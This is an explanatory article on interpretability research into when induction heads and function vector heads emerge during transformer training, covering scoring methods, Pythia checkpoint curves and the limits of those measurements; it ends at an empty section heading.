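# How function vector heads emerge after induction heads during transformer training

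## Induction heads, function vector heads and the question of order

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can pick up a task from the prompt alone, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, a large model will often continue with the French translation, even though its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) have not changed. Researchers have traced parts of this ability to particular attention heads, the units in a transformer that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones.

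Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Function vector (FV) heads encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reported in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that induction heads form earlier in training, and that some heads behave like induction heads before becoming FV heads. Copying might therefore be a step towards inferring tasks, or it might just be easier to learn.

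### The residual stream and the two jobs of a head

Much of the later work builds on the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position, and the running total is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers use what earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

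Multilayer perceptrons, which make up the other half of each layer, work on one position at a time. Only attention heads move information between positions. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at some position after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the multilayer perceptron and $a_{\ell j}$ the output of head $j$. Since the heads' outputs simply add up, an experimenter can take a single head's contribution, average it over many prompts, delete it, or paste it into another run of the model.

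Each head does two things. Its query-key part chooses where to read: the head computes a query from the current position and a key from every position up to and including it, and the better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that position gets. Its value-output part settles what to write: it transforms the vector at the position it reads from and adds the result to the residual stream at the current one. The output of a head at position $i$ is

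$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the head's input from the residual stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ transform $x_j$ but do not affect $A_{ij}$.

Elhage and colleagues point out an odd consequence of the separation. If one head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay", because what the head writes depends on "keep" and is the same whether the current word is "in" or "at".

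### Copying: "the Dursleys"

Elhage and colleagues observed induction heads using the opening of the first Harry Potter book, which repeatedly mentions "the Dursleys". Suppose for simplicity that the model splits the name into two tokens, "Durs" and "leys". If the name has already appeared once and the text reaches "the Durs" again, the correct next token is "leys".

Predicting the second "leys" by induction takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position before and writes information about the token there into the residual stream. The residual stream at the first "leys" therefore contains the information that the previous token was "Durs".

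The induction head sits in a later layer. Its query at the second "Durs" matches positions whose preceding token was "Durs". Its keys are computed from the residual stream, where the previous-token head has already recorded each position's preceding token, so the query matches the key at the first "leys". The value-output part of the head then copies the attended token by raising its logit, which makes "leys" more likely to come next.

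Induction depends on the previous-token head. A head that matched "Durs" directly against "Durs" would attend to the earlier "Durs" and copy it, producing "the DursDurs". Because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output, the mechanism needs at least two layers. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer models. When the current token has not appeared earlier, the induction head attends to the first token in the text and has almost no effect.

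The rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] holds for any tokens A and B, even random ones that never occur together in ordinary text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by two behaviors on a repeated random sequence. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises that token's logit (copying).

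They also hypothesized that induction heads in large models might complete patterns in which the earlier A and B need only resemble the later ones, and that this fuzzy completion might account for most in-context learning. If so, copying a surname and performing a task would not be very different.

### A task that copying gets wrong: "hot:cold, big:small, fast:"

A reader who sees "hot:cold, big:small, fast:" will continue with "slow", which appears nowhere in the prompt. An induction head performing literal induction instead pushes the model towards "cold" or "small", because the current token is a colon and those words followed the two earlier colons. Searching for "fast" doesn't help either, because the word has not appeared before.

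*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes abstractive tasks from extractive ones. In an abstractive task, the model has to produce something that is not in the prompt, such as an antonym, a translation or a capital city. In an extractive task, it has to retrieve the answer from the prompt, such as the first item of a list or the one person's name in a sentence.

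The line between extractive and abstractive tasks is a little blurred. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) gives "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:" as an extractive prompt, with "pen" as the answer. Here too, an induction head at the last colon would wrongly copy "foil", the word after the previous colon. Extractive tasks involve copying, but the model may still have to infer which word to copy. And some abstractive tasks have so few possible answers that the right one appears in the demonstrations by chance. If the task is to label film reviews "positive" or "negative", a model can score well by repeating labels it has just seen.

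Something in the model must represent the rule "give the opposite" while it works on the antonym prompt. Todd and colleagues looked for this representation in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. In a crude first test, they ran the model on a set of antonym prompts and averaged the hidden states (the residual-stream vectors at one layer and position) at the last token. Averaging should largely remove information about the individual words, which differ between prompts, and keep information about the task, which is the same in all of them. They then gave the model a new word with no demonstrations (a zero-shot prompt) and added the average to the hidden state at layer 12. GPT-J produced the antonym 24.3% of the time.

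They got further by looking at single heads. For each head they computed its average output over a task's prompts. They next shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that the demonstrations no longer demonstrated anything, and put the average in place of that one head's output. With some heads this brought back part of the right answer's probability. Those are the FV heads, and in GPT-J Todd and colleagues kept the ten strongest out of 448. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs on that task's prompts:

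$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the chosen set of heads and the bar marks an average.

Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector about a third of the way up GPT-J and prompted it with bare words, without demonstrations. It gave the right antonym for 48.2% of the words it could already handle with ten demonstrations. In the worked example, this means removing "hot:cold, big:small", leaving "fast:", and adding the vector to see whether the model answers "slow". The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues 'The word "limitless", means' with "without limits", but with the antonym vector added, it continues with "finite".

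The vector cannot contain the answer, because the experimenters compute it without using the word in question. Nor is it a fixed step from each word to its opposite, as Todd and colleagues argue. If adding $v$ to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small", adding $v$ to the vector for "small" would have to give "big" again. Then $2v = 0$, so $v = 0$ and the two words would have the same vector. They also found that adding the vector in the late layers has almost no effect. They interpret this to mean that the vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, and that a late insertion leaves no layers to do so.

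In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently proposed a closely related idea at about the same time. They propose that the model compresses the demonstrations into a single vector, and that its answer then depends only on that vector and the query. Their task vector is a hidden state, whereas a function vector is a sum over selected heads. Work on small transformers mostly uses "task vector", the broader term. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a model as having a task vector only if inserting the vector into a prompt without demonstrations works about as well as giving the demonstrations, and better than giving neither.

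Todd and colleagues noticed that FV heads attend to similar places as induction heads, which helps explain why one might suspect a link between them. At the end of a few-shot prompt, FV heads attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations. In the antonym prompt, those are "cold" and "small", the same words an induction head attends to from the last colon. However, not all FV heads keep this pattern on repeated random tokens. A head could keep its attention pattern while training changes its output from the word itself to something about the relation between the words. But similar attention patterns in a finished model are weak evidence about how the heads developed.

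### Two meanings of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of in-context learning. One is few-shot learning, which researchers measure by few-shot accuracy, the share of test queries the model answers correctly after several demonstrations. The other is the tendency of a model's predictions to improve as a text goes on. This is measured using loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower loss is better. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th and called the result the in-context learning score. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the term "token-loss difference" and subtract the later loss from the earlier one, so a higher number means more improvement.

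Olsson and colleagues chose the second meaning because it is more general and does not depend on a particular selection of tasks. They conceded that it fails to isolate particular behaviours, and this is a serious drawback for the question of order. A model that could only copy would make better predictions in a chapter about the Dursleys as the names recurred, so it would show a sizeable token-loss difference. It would still answer "fast:" with "small". The token-loss difference can therefore jump when induction heads form without any progress on abstractive tasks.

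### Checkpoints, ablation and three claims

Most of the evidence comes from two methods, which Olsson and colleagues compare to neuroscientists following a brain as it develops and studying patients with an injury to one part of it. The first method uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Each head keeps its place in the network, so researchers can run the same test on the same head at every checkpoint and plot how it changes.

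Ablation means disabling a head to see what the model loses. Yin and Steinhardt mainly replace a head's output with its average over many prompts, because setting it to zero can put the rest of the network in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. They repeat the test with zeros and with the output of another head chosen at random. These ablations show what a model relies on when it is tested. A fully trained model may no longer use heads that it needed earlier in training.

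The idea that copying leads to task inference bundles together three claims, which need different evidence.

The claim about order is that induction heads emerge before function vector heads. Testing a model's checkpoints can settle whether this is true of that model, provided the tests for both kinds of head are sound. But even if induction heads always came first, the two kinds of head could be unrelated. One ability can precede another simply because it is easier to learn or because it helps predict the training text more often.

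The same-head claim is that some heads that copy early in training encode tasks later. Testing this requires tracking individual heads, because average scores for each kind of head cannot show it. Even a clear case does not show why the change happened. Training may reuse an induction head because it already reads from convenient places, and might have built an equally good function vector (FV) head from another starting point if that head had not been available.

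The dependence claim is that the later ability, task inference, requires the earlier one, copying. It could hold even if the same-head claim is false, since induction heads could help other heads develop without becoming FV heads themselves. Testing it means preventing copying from developing during training and seeing whether task inference still appears. Yin and Steinhardt offered the precursor idea as a conjecture and left removing induction heads during training to future work. Şahin and colleagues call the evidence from individual heads correlational and argue that only a causal intervention on training can settle what it means.

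The dependence claim also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that copying is necessary, so a model that never learns to copy should never learn to give antonyms from examples. If copying merely helps, as the weak version holds, such a model should learn the task later or less well. An experiment that weakens copying without abolishing it tests the weak version more directly, because the remaining copying might still have been enough for the model to learn the task.

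## How the two kinds of head are measured during training

To test whether induction heads come first, researchers give every head an induction score and a function vector (FV) score at a series of checkpoints and plot how the scores change. The induction score depends only on where a head attends, while the FV score depends on what the model answers after researchers change the head's output. A head can therefore have a high induction score in a model that still predicts text badly, but it can't have a high FV score until the model can produce the right answers.

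### The induction score

Yin and Steinhardt draw 50 random tokens and write them out twice, so that positions 51 to 100 repeat positions 1 to 50. The induction score of a head on this sequence is

$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A_{50+i,\;i+1}$$

where $A_{jk}$, as before, is the share of position $j$'s attention that goes to position $k$. In other words, the score adds up the attention that goes to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current one. They divide by the head's total attention, which puts the score between 0 and 1, and average over 1,000 random sequences.

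This example uses invented numbers and repeats four tokens instead of 50, giving "lamp river seven cup lamp river seven cup". At the second "lamp", the head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first "river". At the second "river" it puts 0.8 on the first "seven", and at the second "seven" it puts 0.7 on the first "cup". At the second "cup" it puts 0.8 on the second "lamp", which is the token that followed the first "cup". The head's score is the average of these four values, 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens in the full 100-token sequence would score about 0.01.

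Knowledge of English doesn't help with random tokens, so the test works equally well on a model that has barely started training.

### The FV score

The FV score puts a number on the patching test that Todd and colleagues devised and Yin and Steinhardt adopted. Let $\bar a^{\,t}$ be the average output of a head $a$ at the last token of correct prompts for a task $t$, and let $\tilde p$ be a corrupted prompt, with the answers shuffled. The experimenter runs the model on $\tilde p$ with and without $\bar a^{\,t}$ in place of the head's own output, and compares the probability of the right answer $y$:

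$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after reading $\tilde p$.

In another example with invented numbers, the corrupted antonym prompt is "hot:small, big:cold, fast:". The model gives "slow" a probability of 0.05, which rises to 0.12 once the head's average output is in place, so the head's score on this prompt is 0.07. On a second corrupted prompt, the probability rises only from 0.10 to 0.11, for a score of 0.01. The head's average score for antonyms is then 0.04. If it averages 0.02 on a translation task, its score over both tasks is 0.03.

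Yin and Steinhardt average each head's score over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten demonstrations per prompt. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, use 29 tasks and count only the first token of the answer. Because of the averaging, a head that matters a lot for only one task gets a low score.

### From scores to a training curve

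A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and most of them score close to zero on both measures, so researchers have to decide which heads to plot. Todd and colleagues scaled the number of heads they kept roughly with the size of the model, from 20 of the 1,024 heads in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 100 of the 5,120 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Yin and Steinhardt made this a rule, classifying the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by FV score as FV heads.

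Selecting a fixed share of heads always returns some, even at the start of training, when none does anything useful yet. Being in the top 2% also means very different things in different models. Yin and Steinhardt work mainly with Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The smallest Pythia model has 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head. The rule selects that head even though FV scores in the model are very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the model may be too small for FV heads to emerge.

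The alternative is to select heads by a threshold. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a head as an induction head only if it passes one minimum for attention and another for copying. Seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct qualify, whereas the 2% rule would have selected 20. An advantage of thresholds is that the count can be zero, so they can show when in training the first induction head appears. But that time depends on the threshold chosen, and a head that improves slowly can seem to appear suddenly when it passes the threshold.

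Other studies combine the scores differently. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, summed the scores of all the heads in OPT-66B, an open 66-billion-parameter model, to measure its total capacity for prefix matching. This total could grow because a few heads improve a lot or because thousands improve slightly. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) distinguishes these cases by calculating the share of a layer's total score that comes from its top few heads.

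The most important choice in measuring which kind of head emerges first is whether to reselect the heads at every checkpoint. Suppose head A's induction score falls from 0.9 early in training to 0.2 at the end, while head B's rises from 0.1 to 0.9. If a researcher picks the best head at each checkpoint, the curve stays flat at 0.9. If the researcher picks the best head at the end and follows it backward, the curve climbs from 0.1 to 0.9. Both curves are correct, but the flat one shows when the model has a strong induction head, which is what researchers need to know to establish the order. To test whether the same heads start as induction heads and later become function vector heads, researchers need the history of individual heads, although choosing heads by their final scores creates its own selection effects.

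Kapl and colleagues plot both kinds of curve. They compare ordinary language models with "grown" models, which start with four layers and repeatedly duplicate some of them during training, and with "looped" models, which run the same layers more than once. For the average, they reselect the top 2% of heads at each checkpoint. They also trace the twelve strongest induction heads at the end of training in each of their largest models back through training. In the grown model, ten of the twelve descend from two heads in the original four layers. A head can drop out of the top 2% without losing its ability. One of those two original heads still has a high induction score at the end, but it isn't among the final twelve because other heads, including three of its own copies, have overtaken it.

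The spacing of checkpoints also limits how precisely anyone can date these changes. Yin and Steinhardt use eight checkpoints per model. Kapl and colleagues have one every 2,000 steps for their largest models, which they say is too coarse to show when induction heads first appear.

### Attention without copying

The induction score measures where a head attends, not whether it copies the attended token. Where a head attends is determined separately from what it writes, so a head could get a perfect score while writing something else. An FV head that developed from an induction head might do this.

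Olsson and colleagues found that heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, and that the correlation was strongest among the heads that matched best. The induction score is therefore a reasonable stand-in for copying for the top heads in a finished model. It is less clear whether this holds for a head whose function is still changing.

The remedy is to measure copying separately, by calculating how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the repeated token. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement* does this for ten "opinion heads", which respond to a cue in the prompt that names an answer, and finds that none of them copies on random sequences. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) tracks copying and attention separately through the training of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. It also distinguishes heads that copy single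 tokens from heads that copy concepts. A test on random tokens is likely to miss a head that matches by meaning, because random sequences have no meaning to match.

### Missing knowledge or missing task encoding?

The FV score has a different weakness. A head can raise the probability of "slow" only if the rest of the model can turn the head's output into "slow". If the model hasn't yet learned that "slow" is the opposite of "fast", patching in the head's output won't raise that probability, even if the output encodes "give the opposite". A low FV score early in training could therefore mean that the head doesn't encode the task, or that the rest of the model can't yet use the encoding. This floor effect is an inference from how the score works, and nobody has demonstrated it for FV heads.

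Measuring the FV score on the probability scale would exaggerate how much a head's effect grows during training. Suppose, for illustration, that patching in a head's average output always multiplies the odds of the right answer, "slow", by ten. If an early checkpoint gives "slow" a probability of 0.01%, the patch raises it to about 0.1%, and the FV score is 0.0009. If a late checkpoint gives it 5%, the patch raises it to about 34%, and the score is 0.29. On a graph of these scores, the head would seem to emerge between the two checkpoints, although its effect on the odds never changed.

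Todd and colleagues reduced the problem in finished models by including only prompts that the model answers correctly. Kapl and colleagues compute FV scores throughout training and do not filter their prompts this way. Filtering would be awkward across checkpoints anyway, because an early model might answer hardly any prompts correctly and the set of prompts would keep changing.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence that models early in training encode information that their outputs don't yet reflect. It studies the readout, the learned matrix that converts the last hidden state into logits. In one test, the model must give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the hidden state whether the subject was singular or plural. In Pythia-6.9B,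 the probe was almost perfect by step 512 of 143,000, while the model's choice between the two verbs was still no better than chance. Replacing the readout with one from another intermediate checkpoint did not help.

In small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned, a faster readout sooner closed the gap between what the model encoded and what it expressed, though the final losses were nearly the same. The function vector (FV) score is measured through the readout and the induction score isn't, so a slow readout would delay the rise in the FV score without affecting the induction score.

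However, this lag is probably too short to explain why FV heads come later. He et al. find that Pythia's readout reorganizes mostly between steps 512 and 1,600, and that the model's answers then catch up with its hidden states on several tasks. Yin and Steinhardt see FV heads emerge at around step 16,000. It's still possible that the model takes much longer to learn facts such as which words are opposites, and a test of singular and plural verbs can't rule that out.

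Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, come closer to a control with task decodability, a measure that does not require a right answer. They collect the hidden states just before the answer on prompts for several similar tasks. For each hidden state, they find the ten most similar ones and check whether most come from the same task. The tasks included picking out the first noun in a sentence and combining two binary numbers with AND.

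Across checkpoints of OLMo-7B, decodability and accuracy rose gradually together. If the model had encoded these tasks long before it could perform them, decodability should have risen first, so the result is evidence against a large floor effect, at least for these tasks. But Han and colleagues measured whole hidden states at the layer where decodability was highest, and FV heads could develop on a different schedule.

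Their experiments on the finished model Llama-3.1-8B also show that encoding and answering can improve by very different amounts. When they further trained only the last ten layers, accuracy on the binary tasks rose from 26.2% to 66.3% while decodability stayed at 0.43. With extra prompting on the word-picking tasks, decodability rose from 0.68 to 0.97 but accuracy only from 25.5% to 34.4%, so a score based on right answers would not have shown most of the improvement in encoding.

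Researchers lack a test of FV heads at early checkpoints that does not depend on the answer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a possible method. It ranks heads by how much their average output on a task's prompts differs from their average output on ordinary text. Researchers could calculate this difference at any checkpoint, even if the model knew no antonyms. However, a head's output might differ because of the prompt's format, with its colons and single words, rather than because of the task.

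Even in a finished model, a low FV score doesn't show that a head is irrelevant to the task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies "lexical task heads", which also produce representations of the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these heads are largely different from the top 20 FV heads.

### Writers and cancellers

Both scores so far measure how well a head does a particular job. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found that among the heads that respond to a prompt's demonstrations, some support the right answer ("writers") and others work against it ("cancellers").

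Wang tested three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, on two families of rules. Each prompt had four demonstrations, in which a hidden rule, such as "A if the digits add up to more than 7", assigned the label A or B to a pair of digits. Wang first looked for heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the demonstrated labels, and found 20 to 30 candidates for each combination of model and rule family. Wang then used pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules to measure whether each candidate's output moved the answer towards the right label (a "writer") or away from it (a "canceller"). The six combinations had a total of 54 writers and 27 cancellers, with some heads counted under both rule families.

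Wang then set each group's outputs to zero on 500 new prompts per combination. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, while removing the writers lowered it in all six, by 0.6 to 23.4 points. In the 410-million-parameter model on the first rule family, removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged.

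Before any ablation, however, these models chose the right label out of two only 54.6% to 60.8% of the time. The accuracy results also depend partly on the ablation method. When Wang replaced the writers' outputs with their averages instead of zero, accuracy on the second rule family went up, even though the average support for the right label still went down. The opposing effects on the label probabilities are more dependable, because each effect had the same direction under both methods.

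The heads' roles also changed with the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, one group of heads worked against the right answer on the first rule family and on capital cities but supported it on antonyms, where removing the group lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56.

If FV heads in the usual sense behave this way, averaging their scores can hide opposing effects. A head that raises the probability of the right answer by 0.06 on one task and lowers it by 0.04 on another has an average FV score of 0.01 across the two, so it appears to have almost no effect. Averaging over all the heads in a model would also let writers and cancellers offset each other, so the curve could stay flat while both groups grew stronger. Plotting the top 2% of heads avoids this problem only by leaving out the cancellers.

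Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect does not solve the problem. When Wang did this, the top 20 heads included 9 of 14 cancellers and 1 of 27 writers on the first rule family, but 1 of 13 cancellers and 16 of 27 writers on the second.

These results may not carry over to the heads in Yin and Steinhardt's curves. Wang selected candidates by their direct contribution to the answer rather than by the standard FV score, and doesn't settle how much the two selections overlap. The study also covers only fully trained models, so it can't show when cancellers appear during training.

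### Two measures of in-context learning, two sets of heads

Researchers also measure how much each kind of head contributes to the whole model, usually by few-shot accuracy or token-loss difference, and the two measures rank the heads differently. Yin and Steinhardt ablated one kind of head while leaving the top 2% of the other kind alone, because heads that score high as one kind tend to score fairly high as the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, whereas removing FV heads harmed it considerably. Removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models got larger.

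Part of the explanation is that copying helps a model predict a long document but not answer an antonym prompt. The other part is that the token-loss difference is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, so an equal increase in both cancels out. Suppose the losses are 3.0 and 2.6, giving a difference of 0.4. If removing FV heads adds 0.3 to both, the model predicts text much worse, but the difference is still 0.4. If removing induction heads adds only 0.05 at the 50th token and 0.25 at the 500th, the difference drops to 0.2.

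These numbers are invented, but Kapl and colleagues found much the same pattern when they disabled 9% of the heads in their largest models. After the first few tokens, the harm from removing FV heads stayed roughly constant through the text, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing. In the ordinary model, FV heads still mattered more for predicting later tokens, but removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

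Kapl and colleagues found that few-shot performance improved during training while the token-loss difference fell, because the models were getting better at early tokens faster than at late ones. Someone relying on the token-loss difference would have concluded that in-context learning was getting worse. Measuring the difference only on tokens that the model could not have copied from earlier in the text removes the direct benefit of copying, but the result still depends on how well the model predicts the early tokens.

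## Induction heads form early, function vector heads later

Olsson and colleagues noticed that the loss curve of a transformer with two or more layers has a small bump early in training. Induction heads form during this bump, and the model's predictions late in a text suddenly improve relative to its predictions near the start. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, have no such bump. Olsson and colleagues took the coincidence as evidence that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, measured as the difference in loss between early and late tokens. The coincidence did not explain why the heads form so early or what determines the timing.

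### Predicting the onset

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that batch size and context size are enough to predict quite well when induction heads form. Batch size is the number of sequences the model processes before each update of its weights, and context size is the number of tokens in each sequence. The researchers varied both settings in small GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters, each trained on a billion tokens of web text.

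To date the onset, they approximated each curve of induction scores with three straight lines, for the flat start, the steep rise and the later plateau. The onset is the point where the first two lines meet. They added six Pythia models, which gave them 35 in all, and fitted this equation:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

Here $U$ is the number of updates before the onset, $B$ is the batch size and $C$ is the context size.

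The equation omits the number of parameters because it made no detectable difference, even though the largest model was more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the equation to four fifths of the models and used it to predict the rest, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, depending on which models they held out. Retraining six of the configurations from different random starting weights hardly changed the onset.

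Pythia uses batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, so the equation predicts that induction heads start to form after about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Doubling the context size would reduce the number of updates by about 35%, but each update would use twice as many tokens, so induction heads would start to form after about 30% more tokens.

Few published models have checkpoints early enough to test such predictions. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the first OLMo checkpoint comes after about four billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed. Pythia was the only suitable model family they found, which is one reason so much of the evidence about early training comes from it.

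### What the training text must contain

Learning to copy is useful only if copying helps the model predict the training text. Aoyama and colleagues distinguish two properties of the text that affect whether it does. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context, which gives the model an earlier continuation to copy. Reliability is how often that continuation is correct. In the sequence "A B C D E F A B E F", the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The repeated A is again followed by B, and the repeated E by F, but the other two repeats don't have the same continuation as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

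Researchers trained 60 models on text generated from the word-pair statistics of real web pages, using different combinations of frequency (how often tokens repeat) and reliability (how often a repeated token has the same continuation as before). Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency for whether induction heads formed. For example, copying gives the right next token at 9% of positions if 10% of tokens are repeats and 90% of those have the same continuation, or if 90% are repeats and 10% of those have the same continuation. Induction heads formed only in the first case.

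According to the fitted curve, the strongest head reaches an induction score of 0.5 at a reliability of about 37% when the frequency is 10%, and at about 16% when the frequency is 90%.

In ordinary text, the amount of repetition depends on the context length. More than 95% of passages of 16 tokens or fewer contain no repeated pair, and models with such short contexts never formed induction heads. But the amount of repetition doesn't seem to determine when induction heads start to form. When Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch and context sizes fixed and changed only the share of passages that contained a repeated pair, more repetition made the induction score rise more steeply but didn't significantly change when the rise began.

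They also trained models on entirely artificial sequences. When each token was drawn independently of the one before, no head got a high induction score, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%. Close to the boundary, at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, induction heads formed only when the tokens fell into categories, somewhat like parts of speech, and when a few tokens were very common and most were rare, as in natural language.

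### Why the rise is sudden

An induction head needs several parts to work together, and theoretical work on very small transformers suggests how training assembles them. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) study a model with two attention layers and no multilayer perceptrons. The model reads a list of $N$ items, each followed by its label, and is then given one of the items again and must output its label.

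They prove that if all the weights start at zero, training can change them in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. In their experiments, only three of the 19 parameters ended up large, and together these make an induction head:

- The first makes each label attend to the item just before it, which is the job of the previous-token head.
- The second makes the final item attend to the label that follows its earlier occurrence.
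- The third turns the label the model attends to into its answer.

When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 parameters at zero, the induction head formed in almost the same way, and even slightly faster.

The model learns the three parts in the reverse of the order in which it uses them. Before training, attention is spread evenly over the context, so the model can only read an average of all the items and labels. This average contains the right label, so outputting the average already reduces the loss a little, and the model learns the output step first.

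Training then favors attending to the right label. The model can begin to do this because the average at each label includes a faint trace of the item before it. The trace is weaker at later positions, where the average covers more tokens. Once the matching step begins to work, a sharper trace would help a great deal, and the first layer quickly learns to attend to the previous token.

For long lists, the time this takes grows with the square of $N$, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it. This seems to contradict the equation for language models, in which a longer context reduces the number of updates. Aoyama and colleagues explain a similar conflict with another study by separating three effects of a longer context. It helps by supplying more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, but it also makes the right token harder to find. In the language models, the first two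 effects seem to outweigh the third. Muşat and colleagues' analysis includes only the third, because it assumes that each update follows the exact gradient and that every list contains exactly one repeated item.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, offer a more specific reason for the suddenness. They analyze one attention layer trained to output the previous token, which is the first half of the induction mechanism. The layer can spread its attention evenly or concentrate it on the previous position. Their theory predicts that, as training data grows, the better solution switches abruptly from even to concentrated attention. In their example, the switch happened at about 300 training sequences, with a sharp drop in loss.

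The abruptness depended on softmax, the function that turns attention scores into shares that add up to one. With linear attention, which omits softmax, the copying pattern developed gradually. Lavie and colleagues varied the amount of training data rather than following one model through training, so their result is only analogous to a training curve. But it suggests that a sudden rise can come from the attention mechanism itself rather than from how researchers measure it.

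### The Pythia curves

Yin and Steinhardt plotted the average scores of the top 2% of heads of each kind in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In all of them, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so induction heads appear after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens (within the first 1%) and FV heads after about 34 billion (about 11%).

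Aoyama and colleagues' equation predicts 390 updates, which fits this reasonably well, since the equation estimates when the rise starts and Yin and Steinhardt looked at only eight checkpoints. The match isn't an independent check, however, because six of the seven models were used to fit the equation.

The seven models also aren't independent confirmations that induction heads form first, because they trained on the same text in the same order, with the same batch and context sizes. They all form induction heads at about the same step, as we'd expect if model size has no effect on the onset. The curves suggest that size doesn't much affect when FV heads appear either, though there are only eight checkpoints to judge from. They can't show whether a different batch size or mix of text would change the gap between the two kinds of head. Aoyama and colleagues did not measure FV scores, so their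 equation gives no prediction for FV heads.

The induction score rises sharply, then levels off or declines slightly, while the FV score climbs gradually from around step 16,000 until the end of training. Yin and Steinhardt think this is because FV heads implement a more complex mechanism that takes longer to learn. They also found FV heads in slightly deeper layers than induction heads, where a head can use the outputs of more preceding layers.

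The gradual climb is weak evidence for this view, because the FV score is an average over 37 tasks. Suppose the model began to encode antonyms abruptly at step 16,000, translation at step 30,000 and capital cities at step 50,000. The average would rise in many small jumps, which would look smooth with only eight checkpoints. The induction score measures a single behavior, so averaging across tasks can't hide a jump in it. Separate curves for each task would show whether FV heads develop gradually.

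Even for copying, Aoyama and colleagues found that the share of repeated tokens a model predicted correctly rose slightly later than its heads' induction scores, which measure attention. A floor effect in FV scores could lengthen this delay for harder tasks, but working FV heads would have to go undetected for more than 30 billion training tokens to have formed before induction heads.

### Accuracy that rises too early

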